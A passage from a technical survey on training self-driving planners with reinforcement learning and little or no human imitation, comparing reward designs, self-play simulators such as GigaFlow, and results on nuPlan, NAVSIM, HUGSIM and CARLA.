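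The Plan-R1 planner first learns by imitating a million nuPlan examples. It then trains with reinforcement learning on 100,000 scenarios, without imitating their recorded trajectories. A frozen copy of the first-stage model predicts how the other road users react. The planner proposes four trajectories per scene, and training makes the better ones more likely.

The reward is zero after a collision or road departure. Otherwise it combines scores for maintaining a safe time to collision (weight 5), comfort (2), obeying the speed limit (2) and progress (1). A reference-policy penalty with a weight of 0.1 keeps the planner close to its imitation-trained version. Tang and colleagues report that a much heavier penalty prevented improvements in safety, while a much lighter one made the planner less stable.

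The table gives scores out of 100 from closed-loop tests with replayed traffic. The speed score falls gradually with the amount of speeding, so it should not be read as the share of scenes in which the car obeyed the limit.

| Training | Speed limit | Avoiding collisions | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 96.57 | 94.83 | 91.64 |
| Standard reward training | 99.65 | 93.87 | 94.11 |
| Plan-R1's reward training | 99.45 | 97.32 | 91.94 |
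| Plan-R1 without the speed term | 92.29 | 94.83 | 98.02 |

Plan-R1's reward training reduced the shortfall in the speed score by 84%, from 3.43 points to 0.55. Tang and colleagues do not report separate results for scenes in which the human driver was speeding, so it is unclear how much of the remaining speeding came from copying.

Standard reward training slightly worsened the collision score, even though a collision reduced the reward to zero. The training used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which takes each trajectory's reward, subtracts the average for the scene, and divides by the scene's standard deviation. Suppose two safe trajectories in one scene earn 0.90 and 0.92 because one is slightly more comfortable, while in another scene one trajectory crashes and earns 0 and the other earns 0.9. GRPO turns both pairs into −1 and +1, so a small difference in comfort counts as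 much as a crash.

After the first stage, nearly 80% of the groups contained no safety violation, so minor differences dominated the training. Plan-R1 divides by the same constant in every scene, which keeps the signal from a crash larger. A reward that penalises a fault can therefore fail to correct it if the training algorithm rescales the penalty.

When Tang and colleagues removed only the speed-limit term from the reward, reinforcement learning made the planner speed more than imitation alone had (last row of the table). Its shortfall on the speed score more than doubled, from 3.43 to 7.71 points, while its progress rose. This happened even though training kept the same penalty for departing from the imitation-trained version. The progress reward encourages fast driving and, like RAD-2's, sets a higher standard where the human driver was speeding.

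## Training without demonstrations as targets

Plan-R1 was still first trained by imitation, and a penalty kept it close to that initial policy. Setting the imitation weight to zero from the beginning removes both the initial imitation and the pull back toward it. The policy is then never trained to match a recorded driver who does 70 in a 60 zone, and it can't inherit the speeding from a cloned policy. But it has to learn from the reward everything it would have learned from the recordings, including how to steer and when to move. In the BC-SAC study, where the reward ignored progress, the policy trained on reward alone covered much less distance than the cloned policy.

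### The cold start

An untrained policy acts almost at random. Suppose it has a 90% chance of staying on the road in each half-second, and the only reward is for reaching a goal. If the goal is 30 seconds away, about one attempt in 550 succeeds, so the policy gets almost no reward to learn from. This is called the *cold-start problem*. Moving the goal to 5 seconds away raises the success rate to about a third.

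Penalties can make the problem worse. Early in training, nearly every attempt to drive ends in a crash. If the penalty for a crash is larger than the reward for driving the first few metres, the policy gets the most reward by standing still.

Imitation avoids both difficulties because a cloned policy can already drive a little. Without one, engineers can offer rewards that are easier to reach, simulate enough driving for rare successes to accumulate, or score actions that the policy has not tried.

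### GigaFlow: 1.6 billion kilometres of self-play

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a driving policy at Apple without any recordings of human driving. They used *self-play* in a simulator called GigaFlow. One network controls all the cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians, up to 150 in each simulated world, and learns through PPO from all their experience. The agents drive from random starting points to random goals on eight synthetic maps, which the simulator randomly stretches, shears and flips.

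The policy receives the positions and speeds of nearby road users as numbers, so the simulator does not have to draw images. The simulator runs 38,400 worlds at once on one computer with eight GPUs. A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days. At the quoted cost of less than $5 per million kilometres, a run costs less than $8,000.

To get past the cold start, GigaFlow combines scale with a reward that also encourages an agent to stay centred in its lane and point along it. This gives the policy feedback long before it reaches a goal. Self-play also adjusts the difficulty, because the surrounding traffic becomes more competent as the policy does. *TerraZero* (2026), which describes a similar simulator, calls this an automatic curriculum. Later in training, most steps are ordinary driving whose outcome the critic already predicts well, so GigaFlow discards up to 80%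 of the steps, those with advantages closest to zero.

Each agent also receives its own random weights for the parts of the reward. Some agents drive cautiously, others are likely to run red lights, and a few will sometimes drive against the traffic. An agent observes its own weights but not those of the others, so it has to learn to cope with unpredictable drivers. Engineers can choose the weights when they use the policy, so they can adjust how likely it is to run red lights, whereas a cloned policy would copy that tendency from its demonstrator.

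Without further training, the policy beat the best earlier results on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax. It scored 93.8 on nuPlan, where the previous best was about 92. It collided in 15 of nuPlan's 1,118 scenarios. The team attributed nine of these collisions to sensor noise or invalid starting positions, four to pedestrians who walked into the car without reacting to it, and two to other vehicles running red lights. In Waymax, the policy had 187 collisions across 44,097 scenarios, and the team judged only five of them to be both avoidable and the policy's fault.

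GigaFlow's policy also averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents in simulation. The simulated traffic was made up of copies of the same policy, so this figure is weak evidence of how it would drive among people. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the approach with PufferDrive, another fast simulator, but the resulting models did not reach GigaFlow's performance.

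The variety of roads used in training can matter greatly. When Cornelisse and colleagues trained a policy by self-play without human data on 10 maps, it caused collisions in 43% of test scenarios with reactive traffic. With 10,000 maps, the rate fell to 3%, and 50,000 maps brought no further improvement.

### CaRL: a reward for the first few metres

*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner et al., 2025) simplifies the reward. Earlier reinforcement learning planners for CARLA, such as Roach, earn separate rewards for the right speed, position and heading, as defined by hand-written rules. This detailed feedback helps the policy start learning, but it resembles imitation, with the rules as the demonstrator. It can also teach strange habits. Some Roach policies learned to wait at green lights, because a car stopped at a red light has the "right" speed and earns reward the whole time, and lights in CARLA are red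 more often than green.

CaRL's reward at each step is

r_t = RC_t · Π p_t − T

RC_t is the percentage of the route that the car completes in that step, so a whole route is worth 100 points. Each factor p_t lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the reward when the car commits a lesser violation, such as speeding or giving an uncomfortable ride. A major violation ends the episode, and T subtracts one point if the violation was a collision or running a red light.

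The team kept the penalties mild so that an untrained policy can still score more by driving than by standing still. Factors that such a policy cannot avoid triggering, such as the one for comfort, never fall to zero. Suppose the policy completes 3% of the route with a comfort factor of 0.5 and then crashes, which subtracts 1 point. It scores 3 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.5 points, while standing still scores nothing. If a crash subtracted 10 points, the same attempt would score −8.5 and the policy would do better not to move.

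The simple reward gives less guidance than Roach's, and whether it worked depended on the number of examples per training update. The table shows CARLA's driving score, averaged over five training runs. The score starts from the share of the route completed and falls with each violation.

| Reward | 256 examples per update | 1,024 examples per update |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

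When each update averaged over more examples, the policy trained on Roach's reward got stuck not driving on many routes. A stationary car still earns reward for its position and heading. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that the additional averaging removes noise that would otherwise help training escape poor solutions like this one.

Larger updates also make it practical to run many simulators in parallel. Training on 300 million steps instead of 10 million, with more examples per update, raised the score from 31 to 64. The rule-based planner PDM-Lite scored 73, but it receives the type of each dangerous situation in advance. On nuPlan, Jaeger and colleagues trained CaRL on 500 million steps, and it scored 91.3 with replayed traffic and 90.6 with reactive traffic. It beat Diffusion Planner, the best earlier learned planner, by 1.7 and 7.9 points.

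CaRL's reward explicitly penalises speeding, unlike many rewards in earlier studies. CaRL also designs the reward so that the policy that maximises it also maximises the benchmark's score. Good benchmark results therefore show that the training works, but they are weaker evidence that the policy drives well by other standards.

### ZTRS: scoring every candidate trajectory

GigaFlow and CaRL give the policy a processed description of the scene. Learning from camera images in the same way would require rendering a new image at every step. Li, Chang and colleagues at Fudan University and NVIDIA avoid this in *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025). Their method, ZTRS, uses recorded images and has the policy choose one complete plan per scene.

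The policy chooses from a fixed list of 16,384 four-second trajectories, made by grouping similar trajectories from nuPlan. Every candidate is scored in advance by rules in every training scene, for a total of about 1.7 billion scores across NAVSIM's 103,000 scenes. The score, EPDMS, extends NAVSIM's original score, PDMS, and covers collisions, staying in the drivable area, driving direction, traffic lights, time to collision, progress, lane keeping and comfort.

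Ordinary policy-gradient methods sample an action and multiply the gradient of its log-probability by a measure of its quality, Ψ(s, a). Since the gradient of log π is the gradient of π divided by π, the average over all samples is

Σ_a π(a | s) · Ψ(s, a) · ∇log π(a | s) = Σ_a Ψ(s, a) · ∇π(a | s)

The sum runs over all 16,384 candidates. Each already has a score from the rules, so training can compute the right-hand side exactly, without sampling. Li and colleagues call this *Exhaustive Policy Optimization*.

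The exhaustive method largely solves the cold-start problem. Suppose 1% of the candidates in a scene are good and the untrained policy assigns them all equal probability. A method that samples eight candidates misses every good one 92% of the time, while the exhaustive method learns from all of the roughly 164 candidates at every update. It can still learn too little from a good candidate whose probability has become low later in training, because the update to each candidate's output is proportional to its current probability. On navtest, NAVSIM's set of about 12,000 ordinary test scenes, two runs of the exhaustive method scored 85.3 and 85.5, while two runs of REINFORCE, a standard sampling method, scored 75.0 and 72.6.

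The reward also has to define qualities that a recorded driver would have demonstrated. Li and colleagues tested this by adding parts of the score one group at a time. Extended comfort, one part of the score, measures whether successive plans agree well enough for a smooth ride.

| The reward covers | Progress | Extended comfort | Overall score on navtest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 63.3 | 24.5 | 72.0 |
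| Safety and progress | 83.8 | 49.8 | 82.4 |
| Safety, progress and comfort | 84.1 | 77.2 | 85.3 |

The EPDMS reward has no term for the speed limit, so it does not directly discourage speeding. The candidates also come from nuPlan, whose recordings include speeding drivers. ZTRS can therefore still speed, even though it does not copy any particular driver's speeding.

ZTRS prevents one way of learning human faults, because during training Li and colleagues turned off NAVSIM's exemption for violations the human driver also committed. In one of their examples, ZTRS also leaves a cyclist more room than the human driver did, but they do not count how often this happens.

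ZTRS did best on difficult scenes. On navhard, a set of 244 challenging real scenes and 4,164 rendered follow-up scenes, it scored 45.5, compared with 41.7 for GTRS-Dense, a similar planner that uses human demonstrations. For that result, ZTRS chose among only half of the candidates at test time, and it scored 43.4 with the full list. It also made less progress than GTRS-Dense, so some of its better safety scores may come from driving more cautiously.

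A more direct comparison changed only the training method and target, and tested the planner on navtest. The planner scored 86.2 when trained to imitate the human trajectory, 85.3 when trained with the reward, and 76.7 when trained to imitate the highest-scoring candidate in each scene. Many candidates score almost equally well, so the best one can change abruptly from one moment to the next, and the extended comfort score fell to 18.5 when the planner imitated it.

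Li and colleagues also tested ZTRS in closed loop on HUGSIM, which uses 3D Gaussian splatting to turn recordings from four datasets into drivable scenes and adds other cars to many of them. HUGSIM's HD-Score multiplies the share of the route completed by a score for safety and comfort. ZTRS scored 32.9 in the paper's table, which fits its scores at the four difficulty levels. The paper's text instead reports 28.9, the table's score for UniAD, an imitation planner. GTRS-Dense scored 28.2.

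### DriveZero: learning to drive before learning to see

In *DriveZero*, a report from the carmaker Xiaomi (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a teacher policy first learns to drive by reinforcement learning, using exact information about the scene. A student that sees only camera images then learns to reproduce the teacher's trajectories.

The teacher starts from random parameters and trains with PPO in worlds built from 922,703 recorded nuPlan scenes. Training takes about 21 hours on 96 GPUs. The surrounding vehicles replay the recording in half of the worlds, while most of those in the other half follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for keeping a safe distance.

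Recorded scenes make the cold start easier, because the car begins in a realistic position and its goals are places that the human driver reached soon afterwards. The reward also gives the policy something to earn at every step:

r_t = h_t + (1 − d_t) · ( g_t + (1/110) · Π q_k )

Here h_t is the penalty for a serious event such as a crash, d_t is 1 if that event ends the drive and 0 otherwise, and g_t is a bonus for reaching the goal. The six scores q_k, each between 0 and 1, cover safety, rules and comfort. Because they are multiplied, a high score for comfort cannot make up for a score of zero on safety.

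The teacher's scenes came from recordings of human drivers. In one of nuPlan's standard tests with replayed traffic, the teacher scored 95.2, compared with 93.5 for replaying the human driver's own trajectory.

For each scene, the student proposes 64 trajectories. Training adjusts only the proposal closest to the teacher's trajectory, so the others can represent different choices. A separate part of the network scores the proposals and picks one. This scorer learns to predict the six components of PDMS, the score that NAVSIM's original benchmark uses, so the student is trained on the benchmark's metric as well as on the teacher's driving.

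He and colleagues compared three sources of target trajectories on navtest, using a smaller version of the network:

| Target trajectories | PDMS |
|---|---|
| Human driver | 93.92 |
| Teacher | 93.61 |
| Teacher, with additional goals | 94.41 |

Human trajectories were slightly better targets than the teacher's when both had the recorded goals, much as in the ZTRS comparison. The teacher's advantage is that it can also provide targets for other goals, such as turning left where the recorded driver went straight. All three versions used the rule-trained scorer, which probably made the choice of targets matter less.

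After training on another 237,000 simulated scenes, the full-sized student, DriveZero-Scale, reached a PDMS of 95.3 on navtest, compared with 94.8 for the human driver. Its total was higher because it scored 92.5 on progress, while the human scored 87.5 and lost points almost entirely there. DriveZero-Scale was slightly less safe, losing between 0.6 and 2.7 points each on avoiding collisions, staying in the drivable area and time to collision, all of which the human completed with perfect scores.

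Some of the extra progress is desirable. He et al. show scenes in which the human driver hesitates or stays stopped on a clear road while DriveZero-Scale drives on. A policy trained to imitate the driver would have learned from that hesitation.

DriveZero-Scale's successive plans often disagree. On navhard, its extended comfort score was 44.4 in the real scenes and 44.0 in the rendered ones, compared with 79.1 and 76.0 for the imitation planner LTF. The teacher scored only 18.2 and 10.9. SimScale, a planner trained on human demonstrations, scored 28.4 in the real scenes, so the low scores could also have causes other than the removal of human targets.

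Xiaomi has also tested a version of the teacher in a small fleet of real vehicles. This version trained by self-play in scenes from the company's driving logs and gets its inputs from the vehicle's perception system. The published evidence is a demonstration on one crowded urban road.

### TerraTransfer++: self-play for a camera-based planner

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) at the company Applied Intuition removed recorded traffic and recorded goals from the teacher's training in *TerraTransfer++*. They trained the teacher by self-play on nuPlan's maps, with cars starting at random places. Each goal is 20 to 100 metres ahead along the road, so the first rewards are easier to reach than in GigaFlow, where goals can be anywhere on the map. When a car reaches one goal, it receives another. The teacher drove more than 2.4 billion simulated kilometres in 96 hours on 16 GPUs.

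The student keeps the teacher's decision-making layers and replaces only the parts that describe the road and traffic. A general-purpose image network supplies visual features, and small trainable layers convert them into the input format of the teacher's layers. Training matches the student's action probabilities to the teacher's. It also makes the student represent two scenes as similar if the teacher does.

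A second version outputs complete plans. Its teacher learns from the self-play policy's trajectories, proposes 16 plans for each scene, and keeps the one with the best combination of safety and progress. The student learns to produce that plan directly.

The most relevant experiment trained three methods on the same 1.83 million frames with the same amount of compute, then tested them on HUGSIM's nuScenes scenes. Imitating the recorded actions scored 20.6 out of 100, detecting the road and traffic and passing them to the teacher scored 36.1, and the team's own method scored 57.4. This is strong evidence for the method, but the imitation baseline was weak. LTF scored 40.4 on the same scenes, though it was trained on different data.

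The next table compares planners on NAVSIM. DrivoR-Scale uses human demonstrations and gets its additional simulated scenes from the same source as DriveZero-Scale. The navtest column reports PDMS, so its scores cannot be compared with ZTRS's 85.3, which is an extended score.

| Planner | Training signal for the trajectory | navtest (PDMS) | navhard (EPDMS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR-Scale | Human trajectories | 94.6 | 54.6 |
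| ZTRS | Rule-based reward | – | 48.1 |
| DriveZero | Reinforcement-trained teacher | 94.8 | 51.5 |
| DriveZero-Scale | The same, with additional scenes | 95.3 | 57.1 |
| TerraTransfer++ | Self-play teacher | 95.5 | 59.4 |

The DriveZero report gives ZTRS a score of 48.1, while the ZTRS paper reports 45.5. The score of the rule-based planner PDM-Closed is also higher in the DriveZero report, at 56.6 compared with 51.3 in the ZTRS paper. The scoring appears to have changed, so scores from one paper should not be compared with scores from the other.

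DriveZero and TerraTransfer++ both still use imitation in the last stage, where a student imitates a trained policy, so the student can inherit its teacher's faults. TerraTransfer++ scored 92.2 for time to collision on navtest, below DriveZero-Scale's 97.3, and its teacher was similarly weak at 93.2. Engineers can retrain such a teacher with a different reward, which they cannot do with a recorded driver.

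The imitation gap also returns, because the teacher may react to vehicles that the student's cameras cannot see. The teacher's simulated world has no brake lights or hand signals, so the teacher cannot teach the student to respond to them. Xiong and colleagues suggest that human demonstrations remain useful for such cues. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) instead uses DAgger in a simplified rendered world, with the teacher as the expert.

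### A comparison with planners that do not learn

Beating an imitation planner does not by itself show that reinforcement learning is needed. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) tested sixteen textbook planners, which search for a path and then choose a speed along it. These planners replaced UniAD's learned planner and received the same imperfect information from its perception.

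On the 436-scenario version of HUGSIM, nine of the sixteen textbook planners scored higher than UniAD's own planner. The best scored 41.8, compared with 32.0 for UniAD's. The gain was largest in scenarios with stationary cars. UniAD's planner hit them in 31 of 80 scenarios, and the best textbook planner did so in 13. In one example, UniAD's planner hits a car standing 20 metres ahead after four seconds, while the textbook planner passes it on the left.

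This resembles the parked-car failure that led Waymo to weaken imitation, and here explicit search fixed many of the failures without any new training. But HUGSIM makes the manoeuvre easier than it should be, because it does not penalise driving in the oncoming lane. Search did not help against cars that steered towards the tested car.

Look lists higher HUGSIM scores for DriveZero-Scale and TerraTransfer++ but treats the comparison as only a rough guide. The DriveZero report used an earlier version of HUGSIM with 345 scenarios, and UniAD's score ranges from 25.7 to 34.5 between versions. TerraTransfer++ also trained on 300,000 images rendered from the HUGSIM scenes used to test it.

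### What still comes from human driving

"Without demonstrations" means that no recorded trajectory serves as the target. Recordings still enter most of these systems in other ways.

| System | Scenes | Goals | Surrounding traffic in training | Possible actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GigaFlow | Synthetic maps | Random | Self-play | Not taken from recordings |
| CaRL, in CARLA | Synthetic towns | Planned routes | Programmed | Not taken from recordings |
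| ZTRS | Recorded images | Navigation command | Recorded | Trajectories grouped from recorded driving |
| DriveZero | Recorded scenes and images | Based on the driver's later positions | Recorded or programmed | Not taken from recordings |
| TerraTransfer++ | Real maps, recorded images | Random for the teacher, the end of the recorded drive for the student | Self-play | Not taken from recordings |

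These remaining inputs can reflect human habits. If the goal is always the driver's position five seconds later, it is 97 metres away for a driver doing 70 km/h and 83 metres away for one doing 60. A policy can then learn to drive faster when the goal is further away.

Replayed traffic can have a similar effect. If the recorded driver and the surrounding traffic were all speeding, a policy that slows to 60 may be hit from behind by a replayed car, which cannot react. If the reward penalises that collision, training encourages the policy to keep up with the traffic.

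ZTRS's list of candidate trajectories limits the policy to the kinds of movement that people made in the recordings. The policy can still leave a wide gap where the recorded driver passed closely, by using a trajectory from another scene, but the list would lack any emergency manoeuvre that nobody performed. Even Look's textbook planners had some human influence, since he tuned their settings for HUGSIM partly by how closely they matched human trajectories in another dataset.

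GigaFlow shows that a policy with exact information about its surroundings can learn without any of these inputs. Recorded images are harder to do without because realistic camera views are slow to render. In TerraTransfer++'s setup, rendering them during training would be about 6,000 times slower than simulating positions alone.

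## What goes wrong when imitation becomes too weak

GigaFlow, ZTRS and DriveZero replaced human demonstrations with a carefully designed reward and extensive simulated driving or many scored alternatives. Engineers who only set the imitation weight to zero in an existing method may have neither. In one published experiment, setting it to zero made a policy far worse than the imitation-trained version it started from, and in another it produced plans to drive at nearly 170 km/h. Other policies became only slightly worse, and at least one improved.

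### Collapse on fixed data

The Toyota study *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL* uses offline reinforcement learning, in which the policy learns from a fixed set of drives and never tries its own actions during training. Imitation-trained planners produced the drives in a simulator, with random noise added to their plans. Many of these drives end in a crash, so the team built the cloning targets from human driving instead. For each position the car reached, a program takes the two nearest points on the human driver's path, blends the human trajectories from those points, and picks the one of 4,096 standard trajectories most similar to the blend.

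The team varied the weight on this cloning loss and counted collisions in 20 dangerous scenes, in which another vehicle cuts across, approaches head-on or blocks the lane. It also measured route completion and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) in 137 ordinary scenes.

| Cloning weight | Collisions, dangerous scenes | Route completed, ordinary scenes | Jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.3% | 21.6% | 1.67 |
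| 0.1 | 29.9% | 52.8% | 0.51 |
| 0.2 | 28.1% | 46.5% | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 35.9% | 55.3% | 0.38 |
| 1.0 | 48.8% | 45.6% | 0.34 |

With imitation alone, the same type of planner collided in 65.9% of the dangerous scenes and completed 34.1% of the route. Every run in the table started from an imitation-trained network, so reinforcement learning without cloning made the planner worse. The run at zero still involved some imitation, because its reward included a small term for staying close to the blended human trajectory.

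The paper attributes the problem to the critic. In any given state, the data shows the outcome of very few of the 4,096 trajectories, so the critic has to estimate the value of the others. Some estimates are too high, and the policy shifts towards trajectories the critic rates highly. If all 4,096 trajectories are equally good and the critic's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of one point, the highest estimate is about 3.6 points too high.

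These errors also build up, because the critic's training target is the reward plus 0.9 times the critic's own estimate for the next step. If the critic overrates the next action by one point at every step, its estimates eventually become nine points too high.

In a simulator, the policy would try the overrated trajectory and crash, and the critic would learn from it. With fixed data, nothing corrects the error. The cloning loss limits the effect of the error by keeping the policy close to sensible trajectories. This explanation is plausible, but the team did not measure the critic's errors in the run that collapsed.

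In the table, jerk falls with every increase in the cloning weight, even where collisions rise. The reward has no comfort term, so most of the smoothness seems to come from imitation.

The choice of demonstrator matters as well as the weight. When the team cloned the noisy drives directly, the policy collided in only 17.9% of the dangerous scenes but completed just 16.0% of the route in ordinary ones. The paper calls this policy overly conservative, but it also collided in 69.3% of the ordinary scenes, so excessive caution cannot fully explain its poor performance.

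### Collapse without a critic

A policy can also collapse on fixed data when no critic is involved. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *To Route or to Adapt?*, describe a side study that used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). This method learns from pairs of trajectories for the same scene. The preferred trajectory, τ⁺, was the one the car had actually driven. The rejected one, τ⁻, came from a reward-trained version of the planner and broke at least one driving rule. The DPO loss is

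−log σ( β · [ log( π(τ⁺) / π₀(τ⁺) ) − log( π(τ⁻) / π₀(τ⁻) ) ] )

Here π₀ is the frozen starting policy, β is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the difference in brackets grows. The team combined this loss with an imitation loss, the squared distance between the planned and recorded trajectories.

Without the imitation loss, the average planned speed was 46.6 m/s, compared with 4 m/s for the original planner, and the median jerk rose from 0.8 to 3,627 m/s³. The plans broke hard safety limits in all 500 test scenes, while no other model in the comparison broke them in any. With an imitation weight of 0.1, the plans still broke comfort limits in 53.3% of scenes. With a weight of 0.5 or more, they did so in between 0% and 13% of scenes, depending on the other settings.

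The planner collapsed even though the recorded driving was preferred in every training pair. Li and colleagues did not test the cause, but a likely reason is that the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two trajectories' log-probabilities. If training lowers log π(τ⁺) by 5 and log π(τ⁻) by 20, the difference grows by 15 and the loss falls, although the policy has become less likely to drive as recorded. The lost probability moves to trajectories outside the pair, which could include absurdly fast ones. The imitation loss would prevent this by pulling the plan towards the recorded trajectory itself.

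Versions of the planner trained only on a reward broke comfort limits in 80% to 88% of scenes, compared with 0.8% for the original planner, though they stayed within the hard limits. The reward included comfort, so a missing reward term cannot fully explain this. When the team cancelled the changes to a single layer of one such version, its rate of comfort violations fell from 81.4% to 7.4%. The planner builds each trajectory in many small steps, and the team believes that the training signal accumulated in that layer across those steps.

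Low violation rates can also be misleading. In one test on a real vehicle, a reward-trained version had no violations because the car crept forward for 72 metres and then stopped.

### Smaller losses with fresh samples

Removing the reference-policy penalty did less damage when the policy could generate new plans during training. *MAGNIFIED* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a 5-billion-parameter language model that takes a drawn map as input and outputs the car's path over the next eight seconds as coordinates. The model first learned by imitation, then generated new plans and lost reward whenever one overlapped another road user. The team multiplied the reward objective by 1 − α and the penalty by α.

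| Training | Plans that overlap another road user | Average distance from the recorded path |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 10.10% | 1.785 m |
| α = 0 | 9.76% | 1.872 m |
| α = 0.1 | 8.76% | 1.712 m |
| α = 0.3 | 8.79% | 1.704 m |
| α = 0.5 | 9.76% | 1.749 m |

Without the penalty, the model had slightly fewer overlaps than after imitation alone, but it moved further from the human path. A moderate penalty improved both measures. One percentage point is about 440 of the 43,783 test scenes, so the choice of scenes is unlikely to explain the difference, though the team reports no repeated training runs.

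The reward stage also used only 1.25% as many examples as the imitation stage, which may have left the model too little time to collapse. The tests were only open-loop.

*MindDrive* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lets the policy drive in the CARLA simulator. A language model chooses from seven options for speed and six for the path, and a second version of the model, trained by imitation, turns the choice into a trajectory. The reward is +1 for arriving and −1 for colliding, running a red light or stop sign, or leaving the route.

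After imitation alone, the policy completed 49.3% of 220 test routes. Reinforcement learning lowered this to 46.7% without a reference-policy penalty and raised it to 55.1% with one. Replacing the penalty with a bonus for varied choices gave 49.2%. The drop without the penalty is only about six routes, so it is weak evidence that training without it did harm. The evidence that the penalty helped is stronger, because the policy completed about 18 more routes with it than without it.

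Even with the penalty, the best result came after two passes of reinforcement learning. With more passes, success fell to 45.1%, which Fu and colleagues attribute to the policy forgetting what it had learned earlier. Without a penalty, ANCHOR's robots also lost much of their initial success early in training.

### A robot that improved without a penalty

In *Beyond Imitation*, Sheng, Bai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an indoor navigation policy with the reference-policy penalty set to zero. On 1,111 tasks in rooms the robot had not seen, the success rate rose from 52.0% to 58.7%, averaged over three random seeds. On a real four-legged robot, the fine-tuned policy succeeded in 14 of 20 trials and the original in 10.

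The paper also says that removing the penalty improved the results, but its ablation tables include no run with the penalty. The experiment therefore shows that fine-tuning can work without the penalty, but not whether a moderate penalty would have worked better.

The team also limited how far the policy could change by freezing the layers that process images and the first 11 of the 16 layers that generate trajectories. Only 6.8% of the parameters could change, so the policy kept most of what it had learned from demonstrations. When the team trained the whole network instead, average success was 52.0%, no better than before fine-tuning, and results varied much more between runs.

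Training also used clipped updates. Once a trajectory's probability had changed by more than a set proportion, changing it further in the same direction no longer improved the objective. Without clipping, the success rate was 55.3%.

Clipping is a weaker restraint than a reference-policy penalty because it compares the policy with its recent version rather than the original. The training had eight rounds, each starting from the best policy from the previous one. If the limit were 20% per round, a trajectory could become about 4.3 times as probable over the eight rounds without exceeding the limit in any of them.

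The reward was also unusually complete for its task. It covered arrival, progress, collisions and clearance, and penalised zigzags. For each decision, the policy proposed 16 trajectories, and a program scored them using a map made from the robot's depth camera. Because the program scored every proposal directly, the method needed no critic, which could have overrated untested actions.

MindDrive also used clipped updates and trained only small additions to its language model, yet it still benefited from the penalty, so these two safeguards are not always enough. Departing from the demonstrations may also have done less harm in the navigation task, because a robot does not need to follow human conventions to move around furniture.

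### Other drivers expect human behaviour

A driving policy can be competent and still be incompatible with the drivers around it. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road and each must move to one side. They pass safely if both move to their own right or both to their own left, and crash otherwise. In self-play, a policy can settle on moving left and never crash, because every other car does the same. It would then crash whenever it met a driver who moved right.

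Both conventions earn the same reward, so even a small penalty for departing from human driving is enough to make the policy adopt the one human drivers follow. The same effect preserved speeding in the earlier example, where the reward did not depend on speed. Weak imitation can therefore preserve both useful conventions and faults when the reward does not distinguish them from the alternatives.

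*Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (Cornelisse and Vinitsky, 2024) compares driving policies trained by self-play with and without a penalty for departing from a reference policy, which was cloned from 30 minutes of human driving. Training used 200 traffic scenes. The only reward was for reaching a goal, and any car that crashed or left the road was removed from the scene.

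| Collisions | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Among copies of the policy | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| With replayed human drivers, training scenes | 24.2% | 10.1% |
| With replayed human drivers, 10,000 new scenes | 27.3% | 14.7% |

The two policies had almost equally low collision rates when driving with copies of themselves, but the one without the penalty collided far more often with human drivers. The difference was largest where paths crossed. In the training scenes, among cars whose routes crossed at least one other car's route, 40% to 65% of those driven by the policy without the penalty collided. With the penalty, the rate stayed within about 8 percentage points of its self-play level. Both policies would probably collide less often with real people, who can react.

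In this experiment, an imitation weight of 0.06 reduced the average distance from the recorded human positions from 1.32 to 0.54, while the share of cars reaching their goals fell by only about one percentage point.

The penalty also led policies to copy some errors in the demonstrations. Replaying the recorded actions took the car off the road in more than 12% of cases. Policies trained with the penalty left the road in only 2% to 4% of cases, so the reward had corrected most of these errors. But the rate rose with the imitation weight, and Cornelisse and Vinitsky conclude that the policies were still copying some of the bad actions.

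### How much realism costs

Cornelisse and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with a much faster simulator and 20 billion steps of self-play. The reward was +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or road departure. The table shows results with replayed human traffic. The realism score measures how closely the simulated cars' speeds, interactions and positions on the road match the recordings, and higher is better.

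| Training | Realism | At-fault collisions | Leaves the road | Route completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 0.680 | 2.1% | 0.6% | 100% |
| Self-play with a penalty from 30 minutes of human driving | 0.725 | 0.7% | 1.4% | 99.8% |
| Imitation of the full dataset | 0.755 | 1.6% | 1.1% | 88.5% |

Adding a little imitation to self-play made the driving more realistic and less likely to cause a collision. The last two rows show the trade-off, as the imitation model is the most realistic but causes more than twice as many collisions as penalised self-play. Penalised self-play left the road more often than self-play alone, as in the 2024 study.

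At-fault collisions also became less severe. The share that changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour fell from 23.3% without the penalty to 2.0% with it. Serious injury becomes much more likely above that threshold.

Much of the difference came from rushing. The policy trained by self-play alone reached the goal in 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 seconds for the policy trained with the human-data penalty. Because of discounting, a policy earns more by arriving sooner. If each tenth of a second reduced the value of the goal by 1%, the earlier arrival would be worth 30% more. The self-play policy also swerved around other cars and slipped through narrow gaps, while the penalised one kept a greater distance and gave way at junctions.

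A poor reference policy can do harm. With only 10 minutes of human driving, at-fault collisions fell to 1.4%, but all collisions, including those caused by other cars, rose from 2.7% to 3.9%. Using more than 30 minutes of data did not raise the realism score further. The team thinks this is due to the limited quality of the cloned policy.

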